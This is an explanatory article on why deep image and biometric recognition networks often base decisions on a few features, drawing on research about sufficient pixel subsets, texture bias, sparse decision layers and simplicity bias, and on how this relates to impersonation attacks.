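# Why deep networks rely on few features, and how that opens them to impersonation

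## How a recognition network reaches a decision

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into an output through many layers of simple calculations. Each layer works on the results of the one before it, using numerical settings, called weights, that are set by training on examples. A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "horse" for a photograph, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. Closely related networks recognise people by their faces at border gates and on phones, or by their voices in telephone banking.

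These networks are accurate, but small changes to an input can make them give the wrong output. An input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it is called an adversarial example. In 2013 the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective method for calculating such changes, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. One proposed explanation for why small changes work is that the output often depends on a small part of what the input contains, so changing that part changes the output. Judging this explanation requires knowing roughly what a network calculates to reach its answer.

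### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a picture made of 800 × 600 × 3 integers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network's layers turn this grid into features. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, anything from an edge or a texture to the thickness of the lips.

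Early layers compute small local features, and later layers combine them. *Deep Face Recognition* (Wang and Deng, 2018) illustrates this with a face network whose first layer resembles the edge filters that engineers used to design by hand. The second layer detects textures, the third simple structures such as a high-bridged nose, and the fourth attributes such as a smile or a blue eye. The network learns these features during training because they help reduce its errors. People name them afterwards, and many features in ordinary vision networks are hard to name.

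The last step is much simpler. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a network as a deep feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. For each class k, the decision layer multiplies every feature z by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

sₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + bₖ

The network chooses the class with the highest score s. The standard image classifier that Wong and colleagues studied connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes through about two million weights.

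A toy recognition network might have three features (stripes, an upright mane, a saddle) and two classes (zebra and horse). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent or masked. The zebra score is 3 × stripes + 2 × mane, and the horse score is 5 × saddle + 1. An ordinary picture of a zebra scores 5 for zebra and 1 for horse. The table shows the scores for the same picture after a few changes.

| Picture | Stripes | Mane | Saddle | Zebra score | Horse score | Output |
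| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | zebra |
| Mane masked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | zebra |
| Stripes masked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | zebra |
| Both masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | horse |
| Saddle added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | horse |

Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities using a formula called softmax, which keeps them in the same order. The original picture gets a 98% probability of being a zebra, and the picture of the saddled zebra gets a 73% probability of being a horse.

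### Three claims about "a few features"

People who write about this subject often slide between three claims, and the toy network pulls them apart.

A few features are *sufficient* if the network gives the same answer with everything else masked. In this picture, the stripes alone are sufficient for "zebra", and so is the mane alone. Saying that the network *uses only* a few features is a stronger claim. It would be false of the stripes here, because the mane also raises the zebra score and keeps the answer the same when the stripes are masked. Features are *decisive* if changing them changes the answer. The stripes are sufficient but not decisive, since masking them leaves the answer unchanged. Adding a saddle does change the answer, although the saddle contributed nothing to the original one. The saddle matters most for impersonation because it shows that an attacker can leave all the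 evidence for the true class in place and add something that outweighs it.

Real networks show the same gaps. The standard classifier of Wong and colleagues labelled 74.03% of test pictures correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When its decision layer could use only the ten features with the largest weights, it still reached 58.46%. With those ten removed and all the others kept, it reached 55.22%. So a handful of features goes a long way, yet the network plainly does not rely on that handful alone. (These are averages over a test set. They don't reveal whether any particular picture kept its label.)

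The result was quite different for a classifier of film-review sentiment. The five features with the largest weights gave an accuracy of 53.10%, barely better than guessing, while the remaining features gave 91.28%, almost the full accuracy of 91.51%. Large weights are therefore a poor guide to which features are sufficient, at least in a layer that spreads its weights widely.

Wong and colleagues also built image classifiers that do depend on few features, by fitting a new decision layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This version reached 72.24% accuracy with all features, 69.78% with only its top ten, and 10.84% without those ten. I think this shows that a classifier can rely heavily on a few features with little loss of accuracy, but not that ordinary training produces such reliance.

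Wong and colleagues demonstrated the claim about change on a small scale by appending the word "christianity" to three sentences that a comment classifier had correctly labelled toxic. All three labels flipped. However, the sentences had initially scored 0.51 or 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so a small drop in score was enough to change the label. A sentence with a score of 0.9 would be a much harder test.

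### Comparing people

A classifier with one class per person would need retraining for every new customer or traveller, and developers seldom have future users' faces to train on. Instead, they train a network to classify the people in a large photo collection and then reuse the layer just before the class scores, as *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes. This layer turns any face, including one that was not in the training photos, into a short list of numbers, often 512, called an embedding. Voice systems do the same with recordings.

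At enrolment, the system stores the user's embedding as a template. When someone later claims to be that user, the network computes a new embedding and the system compares it with the template. Comparing the photographs directly would work badly. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel, all equally far from the original when measured pixel by pixel.

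The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embedding vectors entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Because of this division, only the vectors' directions affect the result, which lies between −1 and 1. For example, if a user's stored template is (2, 1, 2) and a new photo of them has the embedding (2, 2, 1), both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.89. A stranger with the embedding (2, −2, 1) scores (4 − 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.44. A system that accepts scores of 0.6 or higher would admit the user and reject the stranger.

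Now suppose the stranger changes their appearance in a way that moves the middle number from −2 to −1. The similarity rises to 0.68, which clears the threshold, so the system accepts the stranger even though their embedding is still some way from the template. In a real network, a change to the face would move many numbers at once, but the condition for acceptance is the same.

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) explains that many face networks scale both the embedding and each class's weights to length 1 during training and drop the constant b. The class score is then the cosine similarity between the embedding and the class's weights, multiplied by a common scaling factor. Some networks, such as the widely used ArcFace, also add a margin, which means that training treats the angle between the embedding and the correct person's weights as larger than it is.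 This forces the embeddings of one person's photos closer together.

Training does not supply an explanation for the network's decisions. The network encodes scars, expression and age in the same list of numbers, called an embedding, which Kim and colleagues describe as "highly discriminative but opaque". Nobody can tell from an embedding that the eyebrows, for example, produced a match.

### What the threshold controls

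Moving the decision threshold reduces one type of error but increases another. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate but rejects more legitimate users.

Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, measured this trade-off for several openly available systems. They set each threshold so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people passed. On a standard set of web photographs, ArcFace then accepted 92.2% of the pairs showing the same person. On recordings of 40 speakers, a voice network called ECAPA-TDNN accepted 94.9% of same-speaker pairs, and an older one, the x-vector, accepted only 45.3%. The two voice networks had performed nearly alike when averaged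 over all possible thresholds, so a single overall accuracy figure can hide large differences at a strict threshold.

Security applications require even stricter settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, cites a mandatory limit of one false match in 10,000 comparisons and reports that the best face systems wrongly reject fewer than 1% of pairs of images of the same person at that limit.

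NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false match rate using pairs of photographs of different people, ideally of the same sex, age and ethnicity. Neither person in a pair is trying to pass for the other, so a rate of one in 10,000 measures accidental resemblance, not how often a deliberate impostor would succeed. The similarity score is also not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Developers use different scales, so a threshold for one algorithm is meaningless for another.

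The comparison described so far is one to one. This is called verification, and it checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Identification searches a whole gallery of templates to find out who the person is. The system returns the closest entry or, if none is close enough, "no match". Some searches omit the "no match" option on the assumption that the person is in the gallery.

Identification is harder because a stranger has to score low against every entry in the gallery. With a false match rate of one in 10,000 and a gallery of 10,000 people, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63% if the comparisons were independent. A single threshold also produces different error rates for different groups. With the algorithm that NIST uses as its example, searches for women from East Asia produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for women from Eastern Europe.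 Part of that gap arose because the gallery held over three times as many women from East Asia as from Eastern Europe.

Speaker recognition determines who is talking by comparing embeddings, as face recognition does, while speech recognition turns sound into words regardless of who says them. A recording that makes a phone transcribe a false command is an attack on speech recognition, so it does not show that anyone can impersonate the phone's owner.

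### Evasion, impersonation and the attacker's knowledge

An attacker may attempt evasion or impersonation. Evasion makes a system fail to recognise the true class or person, whatever it outputs instead. Impersonation makes it output a specific wrong class that the attacker has chosen, or accept the wrong person. In the two-class toy example the two are the same, since a zebra that isn't labelled "zebra" must be labelled "horse". With 1,000 classes, any of the 999 wrong labels counts as evasion, but only the chosen one counts as impersonation.

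A person can evade face verification by moving their embedding far enough from their own template in any direction, but to impersonate a particular user they must move it towards that user's template. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, accordingly rate attacks with a chosen target as more complicated. Raising the threshold also makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, so a high success rate for evasion is weak evidence about impersonation. Terms vary between papers, which makes the two easy to confuse. Kilany and Mahfouz call evasion "obfuscation", while Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for both goals.

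An attack's results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each change to the input would change the output. Researchers study this case mainly because it is the worst one for the defender. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

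An attacker without access to the target model's weights can also prepare an alteration on a different model and hope it works on the target. If it does, the attack has transferred. For deployed face and voice systems, transfer often matters more than a white-box result, because their makers usually keep the weights private.

It is still unclear why the alterations work. One explanation is that training favours the simplest predictive features and neglects the rest (simplicity bias), so editing a few recognisable properties is enough to change the output. A rival explanation is that the network relies on many faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse (non-robust features), or that its features overlap because it stores more of them than it has dimensions (superposition).

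## Evidence that a few features are enough for a classification

If training leaves a network dependent on a few simple features, the network should give the same answer when most of the input is removed. Researchers have tested this by masking nearly all of a picture, restricting a network to small patches, and removing most of the features from its last layer. Accuracy often falls by only a few percentage points, so a few features can be enough. However, a network that uses all the evidence in a picture would give the same result if the picture repeated that evidence many times.

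### Searching for the pixels that are enough

The most direct test looks for a small part of a picture that still produces the same answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for what they call sufficient input subsets, which are sufficient feature sets made of single pixels. A set of pixels S is sufficient for class c if

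f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S masked, f_c is the probability the network assigns to class c, and τ is a threshold the researchers choose, such as 0.99. They mask a pixel by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, which presumably carries the least information.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the search works backwards from the full picture:

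1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and note how far the probability of the predicted class falls.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss matters least.
3. Repeat until the whole picture is masked, and record the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold.

Suppose a picture has only four pixels, A to D, and the threshold is 90%. The search masks D first (leaving a probability of 97%), then B (95%), then A (70%) and finally C (10%). Restoring C brings the probability back to 70%, and restoring A brings it to 95%, so A and C form the subset.

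Because the search takes the best single step each time, it can miss a smaller subset. It is also slow, since searching one ImageNet picture of 299 × 299 pixels (89,401 in total) would take about four billion runs of the network. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient, which estimates in one calculation how masking each pixel would change the probability, and masked 100 pixels at a time. This faster version still finds sufficient subsets, though they may be larger than necessary.

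### How little of a picture is enough

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, three standard networks needed on average between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25 of 1,024, to assign a class a probability of 99%. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90%. The share ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds.

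These averages cover only pictures that the network originally classified with at least that much confidence, which were fewer than half of the ImageNet test pictures. They also depend on how overconfident the network is. After Carter and colleagues adjusted a CIFAR-10 network called ResNet18 to give more realistic probabilities, its average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture.

The surviving pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. To test whether people could use these pixels, they asked four volunteers to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. With 5% of the pixels visible, the volunteers got 19.2% right, where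 guessing would give 10%. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. People classify about 94% of the full pictures correctly.

Carter and colleagues then kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and 10% in each ImageNet image. They tested the original networks on these reduced images and also trained new networks only on them. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

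| Training pictures | Test pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy (ResNet18, 5% kept) | ImageNet accuracy (Inception v3, 10% kept) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Full | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Full | Chosen pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Full | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Chosen pixels | Chosen pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

Carter and colleagues conclude from the new networks that the chosen pixels hold real statistical signals about the class. But the search keeps the pixels that best support the first network's prediction, in test pictures as well as training pictures, so the selection itself may pass that prediction on to the second network. Another of their results fits this suspicion. Discarding 95% of a picture should not make it easier to classify, yet a smaller network, ResNet20, reached 92.5% accuracy with full pictures and 94.9% with only the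 pixels chosen for ResNet18, which is about ResNet18's own accuracy.

Random pixels can't leak a prediction in this way, so they are cleaner evidence. A random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet picture was enough for 64.5% accuracy, only seven points lower than with the chosen tenth. The information in ImageNet pictures is evidently so redundant that a network can learn to classify them from almost any scattered set of pixels. The choice of pixels mattered much more on CIFAR-10.

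The subsets were also specific to one trained network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On those same subsets, accuracy was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and 27.5% for an older design called VGG16. This suggests that networks do not all depend on the same few pixels. Even within one network, the search can mask a subset it has found and look for another in the remaining pixels. If it finds one, masking either subset alone does not change the classification, just as the toy network still classifies the image as a zebra without the stripes because the mane remains.

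Pictures that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than pictures it classified correctly, although the network was less confident about the misclassified ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the subsets larger and raised accuracy. Carter and colleagues suggest that the combined network needs evidence from several members at once.

### Transformers and other newer networks

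The networks in that table are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and combine the results layer by layer. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and let information pass between all the patches in every layer.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, measured sufficiency in both kinds. Their method masks part of a picture and fills the hidden area with blurred and distorted versions of the same picture. It then adjusts the mask step by step to shrink the visible area while keeping the network's output close to the original.

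One test kept only the 10% of pixels that the method ranked highest and filled in the rest with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels. Two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, still gave the target class average probabilities of 74.2% and 76.3%. With the best competing ranking method, the averages were only 56.4% and 58.9%, so a network can seem to need more pixels than it does if the search for them is poor. The standard deviation across pictures was about 25 percentage points, and for some pictures a tenth of the pixels was probably far from enough.

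Newer networks also differ in which pixels are enough for a classification. Trędowicz and colleagues compared the masks for a small transformer with those for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The masks shared only about 13% of the total area they covered. When they repeated the search on the same network from a different random start, the overlap was about 60%, so chance in the search explains only part of the difference.

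### Classifying from small patches

Scattered pixels are an unnatural input. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) instead built networks that cannot combine information across a whole picture. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small patch, converts them into a score for every class, and averages the scores over all patches, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result.

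BagNets using patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224 × 224 picture, put the correct class among their five highest-scoring answers for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. BagNets using 17 × 17 patches did so for 80.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 does so for 92.9%. Some of the most useful patches were odd. For example, BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the ImageNet photographs hold the fish up.

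Ordinary networks partly resemble BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures so that the local patterns survived but the overall shapes did not, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures hard to recognise. They also masked regions of a picture, first one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, when the regions were more than 30 pixels apart, the effect of masking them together was nearly the sum of their separate effects, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks resembled BagNets less, because distant regions interacted more.

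BagNets show that local evidence is enough for classification, but not that a few pieces of it are enough. Every patch contributes to the average, and Brendel and Bethge conclude that current networks rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". This is closer to the rival view that many faint patterns decide the output.

A BagNet adds up the evidence from the parts of an image without checking whether they fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. This matters for impersonation because evidence for a wrong class counts wherever it appears.

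### Texture against shape

The local evidence may be texture, such as fur, bark or the weave of a cloth. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. One showed a cat with an elephant's skin, which a ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. People and networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories.

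The usual measure for this test, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out as a formula, is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, ResNet-50 one of 22.1%, and VGG-16 one of 17.2%. The formula leaves out answers that match neither. A network that gave 10 shape answers, 30 texture answers and 60 other answers would have a shape bias of 25%, although neither cue determined most of its answers.

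Training data can reverse the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. BagNets with 9 × 9 patches ranked the right class among their top five for 70.0% of the original pictures but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. Convolutional networks can therefore use larger shapes, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage it.

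Later work has questioned whether the test isolates texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the "textures" also contain colours and pieces of outline, and that they fill the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds, since removing the texture around the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

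The dispute is partly about definitions. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale". Burgert and colleagues separated texture from shape by removing one type of information at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

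| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on pictures and captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

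The older ResNet-50 depended heavily on local shape. Better training of the same design removed much of that dependence, and the plain transformer gave similar results. CLIP's results were closest to people's. These newer networks can usually classify images without any one of the four kinds of information, so they rely on a broader range of information than the early texture results suggested.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the filters weaken the type of information they target without eliminating it, and that shuffling tiles adds artificial edges. Some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared networks trained with them for the test. The dominant feature also varied with the subject, with networks for satellite pictures relying more on texture and those for medical pictures more on colour.

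*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) combined conflicting shapes and textures in small pictures and found that standard vision networks still classified them mostly by texture. Networks trained with language guidance relied more on shape, which agrees with CLIP's result in the table.

The two kinds of test can disagree because removing texture shows whether a network can classify an image without it, whereas a conflict shows which cue determines the classification when both are present. The conflict test is closer to impersonation because the cat's outline was still there when the network classified the image as "elephant", much as the toy zebra's stripes and mane remain when someone adds a saddle.

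### Few features in the last layer

A network could need much of the picture and still base its decision on a few internal features, since each feature in the last layer can summarise a large area. Wong and colleagues, whose sparse decision layers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, needed only 20 to 30 features per class out of 2,048. They left the features themselves unchanged and fitted new weights β with a penalty called the elastic net:

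penalty = λ [ (1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β| ]

The sum of absolute weights, Σ|β|, pushes weak weights to exactly zero, while the sum of squares keeps the remaining ones from growing too large. α sets the balance between these two penalties, and λ sets their overall strength. Raising λ step by step produces a series of layers with fewer and fewer connections. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

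The sparse layer was also easier for people to follow. In one experiment, participants saw images representing five of the features behind an unnamed class and had to pick which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) trained a network with an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different places in the picture. They selected 50 of its 2,048 features and connected each class to an average of five. Then they retrained the earlier layers to adapt the 50 features to their new role.

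On four collections of images of similar-looking birds, cars and aircraft, the network with 50 features kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of an ordinary network with 2,048. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0% on one collection of 200 bird species and stayed at about 90% on aircraft. Fifty features can distinguish hundreds of classes because there are more than two million ways to choose five of them.

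Much of the model's accuracy came from retraining. On ImageNet, the version with 50 features reached 44.8% accuracy before retraining and 72.8% afterwards, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. The five features per class are therefore partly a product of the method, and one could not simply pick them out of a finished network. Norrenbrock and colleagues also say that a single feature can refer to several aspects of a picture, so five features may stand for more than five recognisable properties. They built their model because ordinary networks use, in their words, "thousands of mostly incomprehensible features" to identify a class.

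An experiment by Wong and colleagues on photographs of ten kinds of places shows how much those features can duplicate one another. The ordinary network was 83.3% accurate with all its features, 83.6% with only the ten largest-weighted features for each class, and 81.2% with every feature except those ten. The ten were enough, but removing them lowered accuracy by only about two points. When Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to the same underlying features, the top ten alone matched the layer's full accuracy of 77.4%, while the rest gave 10.0%, the same as guessing.

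More recent work looks for small sets of internal units that are enough to preserve a trained network's prediction, without refitting its last layer. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that programmers use to find the part of an input that makes software crash. The method splits the units into groups and masks one group at a time. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group, and otherwise it tries smaller groups. For example, if only units 2 and 4 out of eight matter, it discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3.

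In convolutional networks, the units are the maps produced by the last convolutional layer. In transformers, they are the patches entering the final block of layers. The transformer version always keeps one additional unit, which the network uses to make its final decision. This unit has already collected information from the whole image before the final block, so keeping only a few patches does not prove that the transformer needed little of the image.

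The search stops when removing any one of the remaining units would change the predicted class. Khadka and colleagues describe each of these units as necessary only within that set. They note that a picture may have several such sets, as the toy zebra does with its stripes and its mane, and that the search may not find the smallest one.

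## Why training favours a few features

Wong and colleagues and Norrenbrock and colleagues designed their sparse networks to depend on few features. Ordinary training can have a similar effect because of simplicity bias, in which a network may neglect a complex feature even when that feature predicts the label as well as a simple one. This matters for impersonation because a neglected feature cannot correct the output when someone alters the feature in use.

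### How one feature starves another

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how changing each weight would change the network's error on the training examples. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) argues that once one feature fits the examples, too little gradient remains for the network to learn the others. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

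Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how this works. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features, x₁ and x₂. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses the class with the same sign. The margin m is y times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Training reduces the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), and each example changes the weight of feature j by

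Δwⱼ = η × y × xⱼ × 1/(1 + e^m)

where η is the step size. The last factor is the same for every feature. It equals the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, so it shrinks as the fit improves.

| Margin m | Probability of the correct class | Factor 1/(1 + e^m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | 0.881 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

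Now suppose that both features predict the label perfectly but the first is stronger, with x₁ = 2y and x₂ = 0.5y. Both weights start at zero, and every step raises w₁ four times as much as w₂. When the margin reaches 5, w₁ is about 2.35 and w₂ about 0.59, so the strong feature contributes 4.7 to the margin and the weak one only 0.3. Steps are now about 1/75 the size of the first, so w₂ has almost stopped growing. Without the strong feature, training would have raised w₂ to 10 to reach the same margin.

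If someone then changes the strong feature to its value for the other class and leaves the weak one unchanged, the margin falls to −4.4 and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 98.8%. Its prediction follows the strong feature, even though both features predicted the class perfectly in training.

When the strong feature misclassifies a training example, the margin is negative and the example keeps nearly the full learning signal, as the first row of the table shows. Such exceptions can therefore keep the network learning a weaker feature.

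Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. They write s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of two features and z₂* for the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. If the first feature is stronger and the two are linked in the training examples, then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature weakens the network's final response to the second. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training. The internal features of real networks do change, so the theorem is only a guide to how they behave.

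In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could pass through a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser (the rule that sets each step) and adding standard penalties did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

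Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This discourages the very large margins at which the learning signal disappears. They tested it by training a ResNet-50 to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on the worst group, the blond men. With the new penalty, average accuracy was 91.6% and accuracy on the worst group was 83.2%, although they had to tune the penalty separately for each hair colour.

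In another experiment, colour predicted the class of handwritten digits during training but usually indicated the wrong class during testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the new penalty. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour shortcut, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

### What makes a feature simple

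Researchers have no single agreed meaning for "simple". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs if it uses only that feature. The boundary needs one piece if one class always has high values and the other low ones, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

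Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer puts almost all its weight on a one-cut feature when a banded feature predicts the label equally well. This holds even if the banded feature separates the classes by a much wider gap. In experiments, networks with 2,000 hidden units used one simple feature and not the 249 banded features that were also fully predictive.

Other researchers define simplicity by the order in which networks learn. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) reports that image networks first use correlations between pairs of pixels and only later the information that encodes edges. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a proof that gradient descent, in networks without non-linear steps, learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first. That proof uses squared error instead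 of the logistic loss, so the order does not depend on the exact factor in the table above.

The order may also reflect the data more than the network. A second 2026 paper called *Position*, about the science of training, points out that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur especially often. Simple patterns would then come first because they are common in nature or in the pictures people collect. The two explanations are hard to separate for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

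### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah and colleagues separated the effect of a feature's simplicity from that of its frequency by building an artificial data set, MNIST-CIFAR, in which a simple and a complex feature are equally common. Each picture shows a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class, the digit is always 0 and the photograph always shows a car. In the other, the digit is always 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. The digit alone is enough to identify the class, and the photograph alone is almost always enough. GoogLeNet, a standard network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

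Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 pictures that each joined a digit to a photograph. They then replaced one half of each test picture with a half drawn at random from either class, so that it no longer predicted the label. They scored how well the networks ranked the two classes, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing. All four networks still scored 1.00 when the photographs were random, but scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were random. Random photographs did not noticeably change the networks' confidence either. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result.

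The digit therefore determined the networks' output, and the photograph had no influence on it. Unlike the toy zebra classifier, these networks had no second feature to rely on. Shah and colleagues also calculated a single small alteration that made one of the networks misclassify many pictures, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

They tried two common ways of making networks more reliable. One of them, adversarial training, adds deliberately altered pictures to the training data. It raised accuracy on altered pictures from about zero to at least 98%. In effect, the networks learned to read the digit more reliably, but they still ignored the photographs.

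The other method was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles only on synthetic data. When one simple but unreliable feature competed with several complex, reliable ones, every network relied on the simple feature and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% with three, five or ten networks. Combining ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 points when all the features were equally simple, because the networks then relied on different ones. An ensemble can therefore use more features than a single network only if its members learn different features.

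Training for longer does not help either. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that the bias persisted late in training on similar pictures. Its theory predicts that a network will effectively "forget" its other features if the simple ones classify the training set perfectly.

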